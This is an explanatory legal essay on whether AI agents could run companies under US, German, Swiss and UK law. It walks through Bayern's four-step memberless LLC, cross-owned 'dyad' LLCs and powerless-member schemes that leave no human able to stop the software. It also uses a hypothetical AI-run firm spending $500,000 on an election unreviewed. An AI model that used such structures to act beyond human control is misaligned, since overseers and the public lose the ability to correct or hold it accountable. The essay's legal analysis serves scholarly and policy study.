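# AI agents as owners, contracting parties and political donors through existing company law

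## What an AI agent lacks in law and what a company could supply

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with little human supervision. People already use AI agents to write code, research markets and buy things. Buying something means making a contract, and holding money means owning something, but no legal system lets an AI agent do either in its own name. A company can do both, although it is not human either. In the United States, the owners of some kinds of company can agree privately on who makes the company's decisions, and some legal scholars argue that they could hand those decisions to a program. An AI agent might then use a company to own assets, sign contracts and pay for political campaigns, under laws that legislators wrote without considering AI.

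*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder gives the early work to a team of AI agents. The agent researching the market may need data that is not public. To get it, someone has to make a contract with the seller, and sue if the seller never delivers. Kolt calls AI agents in this position "consumers of law". They have a use for contracts and courts but no legal standing to make a contract or sue in their own name.

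### Legal persons

The usual legal definition of a "person" goes back to the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who wrote in 1909 that a person is a subject of legal rights and duties, and thought that having either was enough. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, calls this the orthodox theory. In practice, a legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Adult humans, companies and cities qualify, as do ships in American law. Legal persons do not all have the same rights. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, remarks that nobody thinks two corporations can marry or two humans can merge.

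A rival account, which Liebman takes from the legal theorist Visa Kurki, treats personhood as a bundle of separate abilities and protections. The bundle includes owning property, making contracts, bringing lawsuits and being liable for harm. No single item is necessary or sufficient for personhood. A baby, for example, is a legal person who can own property but has to sue through a guardian. Companies are somewhat similar, since they hold rights and rely on others to exercise them.

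Software has none of this standing. To own something is to have claims to it that a court will enforce against other people. Money in a bank account is a debt that the bank owes to the account holder, and a bank cannot owe a debt to a program, which is itself property. A contract is a set of promises that a court will enforce, usually by ordering whoever breaks one to pay. A program cannot be sued and has nothing to pay with, so a promise from the program alone would be worth nothing to the other party.

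Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The court reasoned that a copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so something that cannot own property cannot be an author under the statute. Transferring a copyright also requires a signature, which a machine has no legal capacity to give. Thaler had pointed out to the Copyright Office that companies can count as authors of work they hire others to make, but its review board replied that Thaler and the program had no contract. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026).

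The appeals court judges were interpreting only the Copyright Act, and they assumed that machines do not own property. The ruling is therefore weak authority on bank accounts or sales contracts, though it suggests that the judges thought the assumption needed no argument.

AI currently has no legal personality in England and Wales either. In July 2025 the Law Commission, the independent body that advises on law reform there, traced many of the legal problems around AI to this lack. It judged present systems not complex enough to warrant legal personality, according to MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies* (2025). The commission did raise it as a "perhaps radical" option for the future. One difficulty, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, is that legislators would need a way to punish an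 AI system that committed a crime.

### The other meaning of "agent"

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control, such as a buyer who orders stock for a shop. An agent who stays within the authority the principal gave can bind the principal to a contract, and owes the principal loyalty in return. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) compares this definition with the one in computer science, where an agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and picks the actions likely to score best on some measure. The computing definition does not include consent or loyalty.

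An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because only a person can be one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the case law, states in a 2006 comment quoted by Bayern that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent. The comment classed the programs of the time as "instrumentalities", meaning tools of whoever uses them. When a program goes wrong, even in a way its user could not have foreseen, the user faces the same consequences as with any other faulty tool. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in a 2024 case cited by Desai and Riedl, in which Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a fare. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline liable.

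*AI Agents are not ready* gives practical reasons why legislators and courts should not simply decide to treat AI agents as legal agents. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while an AI agent's behaviour depends on the firm that trained it, the firm that hosts it, the developer of the application and the user. The paper also argues that these programs cannot meet an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and that the threat of liability does not deter them the way it deters a human.

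The law therefore attributes a program's actions to the person using it, and that person can be a company. Read literally, the *Restatement* comment makes an AI agent that runs a company the company's tool, so the agent's actions within the business count as the company's own, whether or not a human reviewed them first.

### What a company supplies

The most important form here is the limited liability company (LLC), a US business form created by filing a short document with a state government. Its owners are called members, and a member can be a human or another company. Its internal rules come mostly from a private contract, the operating agreement, which sets how the LLC makes decisions and who gets the profits. The members can run the business themselves (a member-managed LLC) or leave it to a manager, who need not be a member (a manager-managed LLC).

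Corporations, the older form, are less flexible than LLCs. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states have followed, requires a corporation's directors to be human beings. Bayern notes that LLC law does not require an LLC's members to have significant power or to be the ones who benefit from the business.

Limited liability means that a company's debts are its own. Suppose an LLC that sells online storage and holds $2 million loses its customers' files, and a court orders it to pay them $3 million. The customers can collect the $2 million, but except in unusual cases they cannot go after a member's house for the rest. The rule exists so that people can invest in a business without risking everything they have. If a company has no members, its own assets may be the only money anybody can reach.

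Harbor Storage can own servers and hold a bank account in its own name, but someone or something has to choose its suppliers and send its payments. Humans do this at most companies, but at Harbor Storage an AI agent sets the prices, answers the customers, picks the suppliers and decides what payments to make. That makes it an AI-run company, meaning one whose decisions an AI agent makes in practice, whoever owns it. Small experiments of this kind have already happened. In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude manage an office shop.

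### Three separate questions

Discussions of AI and company law often run together three questions:

- Is the AI a legal person?
- Does the AI control a legal person, such as a company?
- Does any human stand behind the company that the AI controls?

State legislators have mostly worked on personhood. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or passed laws denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. In 2022, Idaho barred personhood for AI, animals and "environmental elements". Utah followed in 2024 with a ban that is broad because the Utah Legislature (2024) defined legal personhood to cover the rights and obligations of both individuals and non-human persons. Rost also lists North Dakota, but Liebman points out that legislators there dropped the ban from their bill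 and passed only a general definition of "person". In Oklahoma, a bill passed the House 94 to 2 and then stalled in the Senate, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

Tennessee's law is the clearest example of a statute that denies personhood to AI but leaves company personhood in place. As filed, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) defined "person" to include a corporation, firm, company or association, and to exclude artificial intelligence, an algorithm or a software program. The sponsors explained in the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' press release *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) that companies could still count as persons for certain purposes while AI systems could not. The exclusion of AI became law in April 2026, according to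 the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The press release mentions robot chief executives among the worries behind the bill, but a definition of "person" does not stop a company from letting software run it.

It is debatable whether Idaho's ban reaches further. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who urged Idaho to repeal its ban on AI personhood, arguing that it conflicts with the personhood of corporations that operate through AI. Her argument is easy to follow if one sees such a company as the AI in another form. But a court could instead treat the company as the person and the AI agent as something it uses, and would then find no conflict. The second reading is closer to the text, because Idaho's one-sentence ban does not mention companies run by software.

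A bill in Ohio would limit AI systems' control of companies. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) says the bill would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, bearing liability, and holding a leadership position in a business. The leadership ban would apply even to an AI that claimed no rights of its own. The bill was still pending when Rost wrote in June 2026. A draft bill in Delaware, by contrast, would create a new type of company for AI.

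A company's beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls it. If an AI agent runs a company day to day but a human owns all of it and can overrule the software or switch it off, that human is the beneficial owner. Bayern argues that an LLC could also keep operating under software after its last member leaves, and would then have no owner.

### Harbor Storage in four versions

The AI agent at Harbor Storage has decided to spend $500,000 of the company's $2 million on a federal election. Four versions of the company differ in who, if anyone, is behind it.

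- Active human owner. One human is the only member. The owner reads the AI agent's reports and approves large payments, including this one.
- Passive human owner. One human is the only member, signed the papers that set the company up, and has paid no attention since. The owner could stop the payment but does not know about it. In Bayern's view a program can do a good deal in the legal system with no more than this, a legal person who fails to object.
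- No owner. The only member has left and the company carries on as a memberless LLC. Scholars dispute whether the law allows this.
- Foreign entity with no identifiable human owner. Harbor Storage was formed in another country, and its records lead to other companies or to nothing. A human may own it in the end, but nobody outside can tell who, or whether there is one.

The AI agent is not a legal person in any of the four versions. The company is a legal person as long as it counts as one under the law that governs it, which is in doubt only where the last member has left. With an active owner, a human makes the final decision on the payment. In the other versions, the payment would be AI-directed spending, meaning that an AI agent chose its purpose, amount and recipient and no human reviewed those choices.

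Under American law, the money could enter the election in several ways. A contribution is money or anything else of value that someone gives to a candidate, party or political committee. An independent expenditure is spending that urges people to vote for or against a candidate and that the spender does not coordinate with any campaign, such as an advertisement Harbor Storage buys by itself. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums but spend them only independently of candidates. A non-disclosing nonprofit, which journalists often call a dark money group, may spend on politics without naming most of its donors. Many are social welfare groups, called 501(c)(4) organisations after the section of the tax code that covers them.

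## The LLC with no members

The version of Harbor Storage with no owner depends on an argument by Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) argued that an LLC can continue to exist after its last member leaves, under an operating agreement that lets software make every decision. The article started from Bitcoin, which lets a program hold and send money without a bank. One example is a program that stores backup copies of customers' data, charges for the service and pays for its own disk space. Such a program could earn money without a company, but through an LLC it could also own property, make enforceable contracts and hire a lawyer to sue.

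In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen had already described an ownerless company, a corporation that buys back all of its own shares. Bayern added a way to create one with ordinary LLC paperwork. LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities*, credits Bayern with showing that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood, and considers the prospect dangerous.

Bayern's claim covers only the basic abilities of a legal person, not constitutional rights, so it would not by itself settle whether Harbor Storage may spend $500,000 on an election.

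### How to build one

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the construction in four steps:

1. A person, the founder, forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company the hardware that the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
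4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

Nobody now disputes that one person can form an LLC, but lawyers once had doubts about one-person companies. In 1938 Warner Fuller wrote in the *Harvard Law Review* that the statutes of the time, taken at face value, gave almost no authority for a one-person corporation. Such companies spread anyway. Bayern uses this history to argue that company law has absorbed odd structures before.

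The operating agreement relies on freedom of contract, the principle that the people who set up an LLC may arrange its internal affairs as they like. Delaware's LLC statute declares a policy of giving this principle "the maximum effect". Bayern concludes in *Business Law Beyond Business* that an agreement can now direct a company without any particular human in charge. In one of the article's examples, a dog could control an LLC if the agreement specified conditions that the dog could trigger.

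A court must be able to verify what the software decided. Harbor Storage's agreement might say, for instance, that the company will make any payment that carries the AI agent's digital signature. The software can be as simple as an automatic escrow agent, one of Bayern's examples, which holds money until both sides of a deal have done their part.

The transfer is possible because an LLC can own property. It matters because a founder who kept the servers could still switch them off. *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, Häusermann's comment on Bayern from the perspective of Swiss law, also describes the LLC as owning the system that operates it. Owning the system is harder if the AI agent runs on a rented model. Harbor Storage could own its servers and customer records, but the model's developer could still cancel the subscription.

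The withdrawal is the disputed step. A member can leave an LLC (lawyers call this "dissociating"), but state laws also govern what happens when no members remain.

### The 90-day rule

More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, according to Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, published the act in 2006 and amended it in 2013. The act dissolves an LLC after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members".

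Dissolution starts a period called winding up, in which the company collects what others owe it, pays its debts and distributes what is left. The company ceases to exist only after that.

Bayern's argument depends on whether the founder can switch off the 90-day rule. Some rules of company law are defaults, which the owners can change by agreement, and others are mandatory. The 2006 act collects its mandatory rules in a list of eleven things that an operating agreement may not do. For example, the agreement may not remove the company's capacity to sue and be sued, change which state's law governs the company's internal affairs, or eliminate the obligation of good faith. The list also covers a court's power to dissolve the company in certain cases and the duty to wind it up after dissolution, but it does not include the 90-day rule.

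| Rule in the uniform act | Can the operating agreement change it? |
|---|---|
| The company dissolves when all the members consent | Yes |
| The company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members | Yes |
| A court may dissolve the company on a member's application | No |
| The state may dissolve the company administratively (2013 version) | No |
| A dissolved company must wind up its business | No |

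The omission was probably deliberate, though Bayern wondered in 2014 whether it was "an oversight". The drafters' commentary on the 2006 act already described the 90-day rule as a default. As Bayern points out, the 2013 commentary treats every ground for dissolution as a default except dissolution by a court or by the state.

This doesn't show that the drafters had permanently memberless companies in mind. The 2014 article gives a more ordinary case, in which a family holds its assets in an LLC, the surviving parent dies, and the children have thirty days to elect to take over. The company may have no members during that time. A family might well want to extend the 90-day limit to 120 days, and it can, because the limit is a default rule. Removing the limit altogether goes much further, although the act sets no maximum.

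New York and Delaware law are less favourable to Bayern's argument than the uniform act. A New York LLC dissolves when it has no members unless, within 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", the last member's legal representative agrees to continue the company and to bring in a new member. Bayern reads this exception as permission for a memberless LLC to exist for that period, but the period is a deadline for finding a successor. Delaware's rule is similar, with a default period of 90 days, and treats the new member as having joined when the last one left.

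A founder in either state could write a very long period into the agreement, and Harbor Storage might then run for decades while it formally waited for a successor. If none came, a court could decide that the company had dissolved on the day the founder left. The uniform act does not create this doubt, because its 90-day rule does not require the company to be waiting for a successor.

Virginia's statute may be the most permissive. On Bayern's reading, it provides for LLCs that begin with no members, and it sets no default limit on how long an LLC can continue without members after the last one leaves.

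A founder needs only one favourable state, because under the internal affairs doctrine the law of the place of formation governs a company's internal organisation, wherever the company does business. Harbor Storage could therefore form in a state that follows the uniform act and sell storage to New Yorkers without falling under New York's rule on memberless LLCs. The doctrine is well settled between American states, and Bayern cites decisions of the US Supreme Court and the Delaware Supreme Court in support. Because the doctrine covers only internal organisation, New York could still regulate what the company does there.

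Whether a company can exist without members outside the United States depends on each country's company law. In 2017, Bayern, Burri, Häusermann and colleagues compared the memberless American LLC with German, Swiss and UK law.

### Harbor Storage after its founder leaves

Suppose the founder forms Harbor Storage under the uniform act, puts the AI agent in charge through the operating agreement, transfers the servers and the $2 million to the company, and then withdraws.

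- Day 0. The company keeps its name, its contracts and its money. The founder no longer has a vote but, under the act's default rules, still has a right to a share of any profits that the company decides to pay out. A founder who wants nobody behind the company has to give up this right too.
- Days 1 to 90. The company has no members and has not dissolved, whether or not the agreement changes the 90-day rule. The AI agent can go on selling storage and paying suppliers. If someone joins as a member on day 60 and leaves the next day, the count starts again, because the 90 days must be consecutive.
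- After day 90, with the default rule in place. The company dissolves and has to wind up. Once it has paid its debts, the remaining money goes to whoever holds the right to distributions, which will usually be the founder.
- After day 90, with the rule switched off. On Bayern's reading the company simply continues. On a stricter reading it is now winding up, whatever the agreement provides.

The disputed clause therefore matters less for a single payment than for a permanent business. If the AI agent sends the $500,000 on day 30, Harbor Storage has no members but is still an ordinary company under the dissolution rules. If the agent waits until day 120 and the company has dissolved by then, the company exists only to wind up its affairs, and it is hard to see how election spending would serve that purpose.

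Bayern points out that winding up a company can take years and that people who are not members can carry it out. An algorithm could therefore control even a dissolved company, at least for the purpose of winding it up. That would give an AI agent extra time, but the agent would have to spend it closing the business.

A company that survives day 90 will soon have trouble with its annual report. Since 2013 the uniform act has required the report to name at least one member if the LLC is member-managed, or one manager if it is manager-managed. Bayern's founder sets up a member-managed LLC, so after the founder withdraws, the company has no member to name. A state can dissolve a company that fails to file its reports, and the operating agreement cannot remove that power. Harbor Storage could try to avoid this by appointing another company as its manager, but that would just raise the question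 of who is behind the other company.

Harbor Storage also has to respond to lawsuits, because a court can rule for the other side by default if nobody answers. Bayern suggests that the software could hire a lawyer when it needs one, or that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer at the start, with authority only to defend the company.

Even with no members, Harbor Storage owns its AI agent's software and servers as long as the company exists. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan 2026) discusses the harder case, in which an AI system keeps working and earning money after the record of its owner is lost. One example is an automated newsletter that keeps collecting subscriptions and paying its bills.

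Fagan would usually assign an AI system to the person it can be traced to. If it cannot be traced to anyone and runs on a large provider's cloud servers, Fagan would generally give it to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. Governments or charities could pay bounties if capturing the system cost more than it was worth. Harbor Storage's software might become untraceable if the company ceased to exist while copies kept running. Until then, the company's title to the software is traceable, even though no human owns the company.

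### Statutes that presuppose members

Bayern's main critic is Matthew Scherer. In the passages that Bayern quotes from *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Scherer argues that LLC statutes assume throughout that an LLC has members. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". Scherer concludes from definitions like this that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless".

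Bayern replies that a definition should not override the rules that deal directly with LLCs without members. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute has a rule for LLCs that lose their last member. If the definition does not end the company on its first day without members, it is hard to see how it could do so later. The argument seems right, and the uniform act's 90-day rule supports it, because the 90 days would have no function if an LLC stopped being an LLC as soon as its last member left.

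The uniform act recognises only member-managed and manager-managed LLCs, and it defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed. A company with no members and no manager is therefore member-managed by definition, although Scherer also argues that it fits neither category and so falls outside the act.

Scherer also notes that New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", and takes this as a strong signal that the legislators meant humans to have ultimate control. Bayern answers that legislators often write "his or her" in provisions that plainly cover companies too, and that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. The pronoun argument is weak because it would rule out that common business practice.

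Bayern's argument is weaker on shelf companies, which someone registers in advance and keeps until a buyer needs one. Bayern cites the uniform act's provisions on them as proof that its drafters accepted memberless LLCs. Under the 2006 act, an organiser could file the first document before there were any members, but the LLC did not come into existence until someone became a member and the organiser filed a second document confirming it. The drafters removed this option in 2013. The act therefore gives clear support for a company that temporarily loses its members, but not for one that never has any.

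Scherer's last textual argument is that the operating agreement cannot decide when an LLC must dissolve, because the uniform act does not expressly give it that power. Bayern's reply is stronger on this point, because the act lets the agreement govern the company's activities and separately lists what the agreement may not change, and the commentary describes the 90-day rule as a default.

Overall, the text of the uniform act supports Bayern's reading. A judge who wanted to rule the other way would do better to rely on the act's purpose, and hold that the drafters let families and businesses adjust how long an LLC can go without members but did not mean to let it go without them permanently.

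### Whether a court would intervene

More broadly, Scherer objects that judges would find the result absurd and refuse to allow it. Bayern thinks a court would need a substantive reason to reject the structure, but does not insist on a literal reading whatever the consequences.

By the time a case arises, a court may struggle to find a reason to dissolve the LLC. Bayern imagines a robot-controlled LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls its owner, and they or the seller go to court. If the judge declares the LLC dissolved, should the seller get the house back and also keep the price? It is unclear what claim the seller or the neighbours would have, since the LLC has paid in full and harmed nobody. In another of Bayern's examples, an online service that brokers cloud storage might have made millions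 of transactions before anyone objected.

These cases are easy for Bayern because the companies in them are harmless. If Harbor Storage spent a quarter of its money on an election, the losing side would have a strong motive to look for grounds to challenge it. The state, unlike neighbours, can also sue to dissolve any LLC, and Bayern accepts that this includes one with no members.

Under the uniform act, a member can ask a court to dissolve an LLC if, for instance, it is no longer reasonably practicable to run the business in line with its operating agreement. The agreement cannot remove the court's power to do this, but once the founder, its last member, has gone, no member can make the request. Courts are also reluctant to use the power. A Delaware judge wrote in 2009 that dissolution is "a limited remedy that this court grants sparingly".

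An outsider might never find out that an LLC has no members, because operating agreements are private documents. Bayern adds that the people behind an LLC could rewrite the agreement once a dispute began, or falsely name someone as a member. This may be true, but it only shows that the law is hard to enforce, since people can also hide things that are plainly illegal.

Bayern also argues that legislators are moving towards giving software more authority in companies. Vermont, for example, has created a kind of LLC whose governance can run wholly or partly on a blockchain, meaning through code on a shared digital ledger. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several states have changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through code. These changes could also suggest that ordinary LLC law did not already allow all this, since the states would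 then have had less need for new statutes.

Bayern sees such companies as an opportunity. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises Bayern's 2021 book, *Autonomous Organizations*, as arguing that companies run by non-human agents are less scary than they sound. Whether they are desirable is separate from whether LLC statutes permit them, but a judge deciding whether a result is absurd will probably consider both.

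Bayern's 2019 essay uses statutes, official commentary and rulings about more conventional companies to predict what courts would do. It cites no decision about a memberless LLC run by software.

### An agreement without parties

A contract normally needs at least two parties, and the uniform act's drafters describe the operating agreement as the foundational contract among a company's owners. After its founder leaves, Harbor Storage has no owners who could be parties to that agreement.

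LLC law already departs from the ordinary idea of a contract by letting a sole member adopt an operating agreement with no other party. Bayern describes a modern company's governing document as a contract "or at least something closely akin to a contract", with powers that come from statute. Bayern also points to Minnesota's LLC statute, which provides for a company that has an operating agreement before it has any members. An agreement can therefore exist for a time without members, but whether it can do so permanently is still disputed.

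The legal scholar Lauren Scholz objects that a contract that defers to an algorithm may be too indefinite to enforce. An agreement to do "whatever the software decides" leaves a lot unspecified. Bayern answers that courts enforce far vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make the terms as exact as necessary. Harbor Storage's agreement could list the kinds of payment the AI agent may make and set a limit on each.

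It is less clear who would enforce those limits. If the agreement capped political spending at $100,000 and the AI agent spent $500,000, a member could normally go to court, but Harbor Storage has no members. The uniform act lets the company enforce the agreement, but the AI agent decides whether the company sues. The founder could give an outsider, such as a lawyer or accountant, the power to object, but that would bring back some human oversight.

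### A thousand powerless members

A founder might also stay on as the sole member and promise to leave the software alone. The objection is that the founder keeps the formal power to amend the operating agreement. Bayern largely agrees and calls the structure "fragile". By default, the founder could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the company's money.

The withdrawal solves this problem by removing the founder, but Bayern also describes ways to keep human members and make them powerless. Under the uniform act, an operating agreement can make any amendment depend on an outsider's approval or on some condition being met. A founder could choose a condition that is very unlikely to be met. Alternatively, two LLCs could own each other.

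The most elaborate version has 1,000 members. The founder picks them largely at random from many places and pays each a small sum to join. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new business decision or any change to the agreement. The founder then pays 20 of them a little more to promise to vote no on everything. That leaves at most 980 yes votes, so no proposal can pass, and the software runs a company that the members own on paper.

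Four people who like the project could do the same thing more cheaply. They would all remain members, require unanimous consent to interfere with the software, and sign private contracts promising not to interfere or ask a court to dissolve the company.

In the shorter 2019 article, Bayern asks whether a memberless LLC really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, if at all. If it does not, banning memberless LLCs would achieve little, since anyone could comply by adding powerless members. Bayern thinks courts would struggle to distinguish autonomous companies from nearly autonomous ones. Harbor Storage with a passive human owner is also nearly autonomous, for as long as the owner leaves the software alone.

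The comparison is convincing for day-to-day control, but members have rights that do not depend on winning a vote. Any one of the thousand could ask a court to dissolve the company on the grounds in the uniform act, and the operating agreement could not remove the court's power to do so. The members could promise in separate contracts not to ask, but the founder would have to rely on a thousand strangers to keep that promise. An investigator trying to find out who owned the company could also question a thousand people. If Harbor Storage had no members, the investigator could question only the founder, who would already have left.

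## Other company structures an AI agent could control

An AI agent may not need a memberless LLC, because LLC law lets one company be a member of another. Two LLCs can therefore be members of each other, with no human member in either. A human can also remain the owner and promise not to interfere with the software. Some jurisdictions have passed special statutes for organisations run by code.

### Two companies that own each other

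Bayern described cross-ownership in a footnote, which LoPucki quotes. Applied to Harbor Storage, it works like this:

1. The founder forms two member-managed LLCs, Harbor Storage and a sister company, with identical operating agreements that put the AI agent in charge.
2. The founder makes each company a member of the other.
3. The founder withdraws from both.

Each company now has one member, so the 90-day rule for companies without members does not apply. LoPucki calls the pair a "dyad".

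LoPucki thinks Bayern's claim about memberless LLCs is "questionable" under both New York's statute and the uniform act, but accepts that cross-ownership works. LLC statutes contemplate at least one member, but their definition of the "persons" who can be members includes companies, and they do not require the chain of ownership to end with a human. LoPucki concludes that cross-ownership is probably available in all, or nearly all, American jurisdictions.

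Scherer's main objection to the memberless LLC is that an LLC by definition has members. This doesn't apply to cross-owned LLCs, because each is a member of the other. Cross-ownership also solves the problem with the annual report, since Harbor Storage can name its sister company as its member. Each company can still ask a court to dissolve the other, but the AI agent decides whether either does.

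This structure has its own weaknesses. If a court dissolved the sister company, Harbor Storage would eventually lose its only member and again face the dispute about memberless LLCs. A judge might also be suspicious of the circular ownership. Delaware's corporation statute, for instance, bars a majority-owned subsidiary from voting its shares in its parent company. LoPucki notes that human managers can use circular ownership to keep themselves in office, and a judge could see an AI agent as doing the same.

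Delaware courts follow the doctrine of independent legal significance: a step that one section of the corporation statute allows does not become unlawful because another section would have blocked the same result. This makes it harder to challenge a structure merely because it avoids a rule. The statutory text supports cross-ownership better than it supports the memberless LLC, though a court that cared mainly about purpose might treat them alike.

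### Corporations and partnerships

Bayern considered an autonomous corporation impossible because corporation statutes require human directors. LoPucki replies that a corporation doesn't always need directors. Delaware lets a corporation's certificate of incorporation provide for another form of management, and LoPucki tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation. Its certificate stated that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. Delaware accepted the certificate and, later, an annual report that named no director. In August 2017 the state's website still listed the corporation as in good standing.

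The filing office did not object in this test, but a court might not uphold the arrangement. A law professor was also responsible for both companies.

The Model Business Corporation Act lets shareholders agree to eliminate the board, and a sole shareholder can do so alone. An LLC controlled by an AI agent could therefore be a corporation's only shareholder and manage it directly. An AI agent could also control a limited partnership through companies. The partnership needs a general partner, who manages the business, and a limited partner, who mostly invests, and both can be companies.

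### An owner who promises not to interfere

If the company has a passive human owner, its validity isn't in dispute, but the owner's promise not to interfere is hard to enforce. If the owner makes that promise only to the company, Harbor Storage, the company could in principle sue over a breach, but an owner who can rewrite the operating agreement can also make the company drop the lawsuit. A promise to an outsider, such as a lender who trusts the AI agent's judgement more than the owner's, is harder to escape. Even then, a court might well award the lender money and leave the owner in control.

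Bayern uses the passive owner to argue that companies with no humans add little risk, since software can already do so much with one willing human's help. LoPucki disagrees for three reasons:

- A human controller would stop somewhere, while software may be indifferent to the harm it does.
- A government can threaten a human controller with prison, and friends and relatives can apply pressure.
- Software is easier to copy. Duplicating a company that a human controls means either recruiting another human or leaving the same one in charge of every copy, which gives courts a reason to treat the copies as one company.

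How much these differences matter depends on how passive the owner is. An owner who never reads the AI agent's reports will not stop the $500,000 payment out of conscience, but a prosecutor or a journalist can call that owner, who can then switch the software off. If Harbor Storage and its sister company own each other, there is no human owner to call. LoPucki's definition of an algorithmic entity reflects this difference by requiring that the algorithm make the decisions without human participation and that its human creator no longer be able to modify it.

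Some owners may become passive without promising anything. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) warns that people who run a company may come to defer to an AI system they only meant to consult. It suggests watching how often managers turn to the system, what they ask it, and how often they cite its answers to justify a decision. Harbor Storage's active owner could keep approving every large payment without really reviewing any of them anymore.

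### Statutes for organisations run by code

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes some or all of its decisions through smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Members typically vote with digital tokens. Wyoming passed a statute for DAOs in 2021, followed by Tennessee and the Marshall Islands in 2022 and Utah in 2023.

Wyoming's DAO statute supplements its LLC law. As enacted in 2021, it required a DAO to have at least one member and a registered agent, a contact in the state who accepts legal papers. Smart contracts could manage the DAO, but only if they could be updated. A DAO dissolved if it went a year without approving a proposal or taking any action. Wyoming has since amended the statute. Tennessee's law followed a similar model, while Utah created a separate type of entity. The Marshall Islands lets a DAO register as an LLC, with a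 registered agent there.

Companies can be members of ordinary LLCs, so requiring an LLC to have a member does not mean requiring a human member. Identifying a company's registered agent also reveals little about who owns it. LoPucki points out that Delaware corporations must have a registered office and name a human contact for correspondence, but Delaware law does not require that person to know who owns the company.

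These statutes are also a poor fit for Harbor Storage. A smart contract follows fixed rules that outsiders can usually inspect, whereas the AI agent runs on ordinary servers and uses its own judgement. The agent could send instructions to a smart contract, but an ordinary LLC's operating agreement can adopt the agent's decisions without a blockchain.

### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

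In a 2017 article, Bayern and colleagues found less room for AI-run companies in Europe than in the United States. The main obstacle is usually a rule that a human must hold some office.

The GmbH is the German form closest to an LLC. It needs a member when it is formed but can lose its only member later, for example if the company inherits its own shares. German lawyers have argued about the resulting "Kein-Mann-GmbH" (no-man company) since Max Hachenburg wrote about it in 1915. Hachenburg thought it could last indefinitely. Others hold that any act creating one is void, and the prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before dissolution.

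One of the main objections is that a company without members has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that an AI system could make them. This weakens the objection, but only a human can be a GmbH's director. They also read German law as requiring a human member, while according to LoPucki's survey another company can be the member. LoPucki is more likely to be right, since German companies routinely own GmbH subsidiaries.

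Swiss companies must have at least one member and at least one human in charge. Swiss law also rules out a corporation that owns all of its own shares, directly or through a subsidiary, because nobody could then vote at the shareholders' meeting. The directors may let software make management decisions, but a court might hold them liable as if they had made those decisions themselves. A shareholder could promise to cover a director's losses.

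A Swiss foundation is more promising, because it never has members. It is a fund of assets dedicated to a purpose, and it may operate a business. But it needs a board of humans, normally at least three, and a public authority supervises it permanently. Its purpose must also benefit somebody, so a foundation that existed only to keep an AI agent running might not qualify, though one that stored public archives probably would.

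In the United Kingdom, every company needs at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership (LLP) does not. An LLP needs two members, both of which can be companies, and they can agree privately to treat software's decisions as the partnership's own. The members would still have to approve the accounts and official returns.

Bayern and colleagues also consider what would happen if both members left an LLP at the same time. The statute makes a member personally liable for carrying on alone for more than six months, but here no member would remain. The partnership could continue for a time, though a creditor could ask a court to wind it up. The registrar could also eventually strike it off because nobody could sign its accounts. Bayern and colleagues therefore prefer an LLP that keeps two members. In theory, those members could be two American LLCs that own each other, leaving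 no human in the structure.

LoPucki's 2018 survey covers these three countries and five other jurisdictions. For each, it examines the common type of company that was most open to control by software. All eight jurisdictions required a member or shareholder at formation, and all allowed another company to fill that role.

| Company type | Human who must hold a post | Is circular ownership prohibited? |
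|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | No |
| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company (United Arab Emirates) | None | Weakly |
| UK company | One director | Yes |
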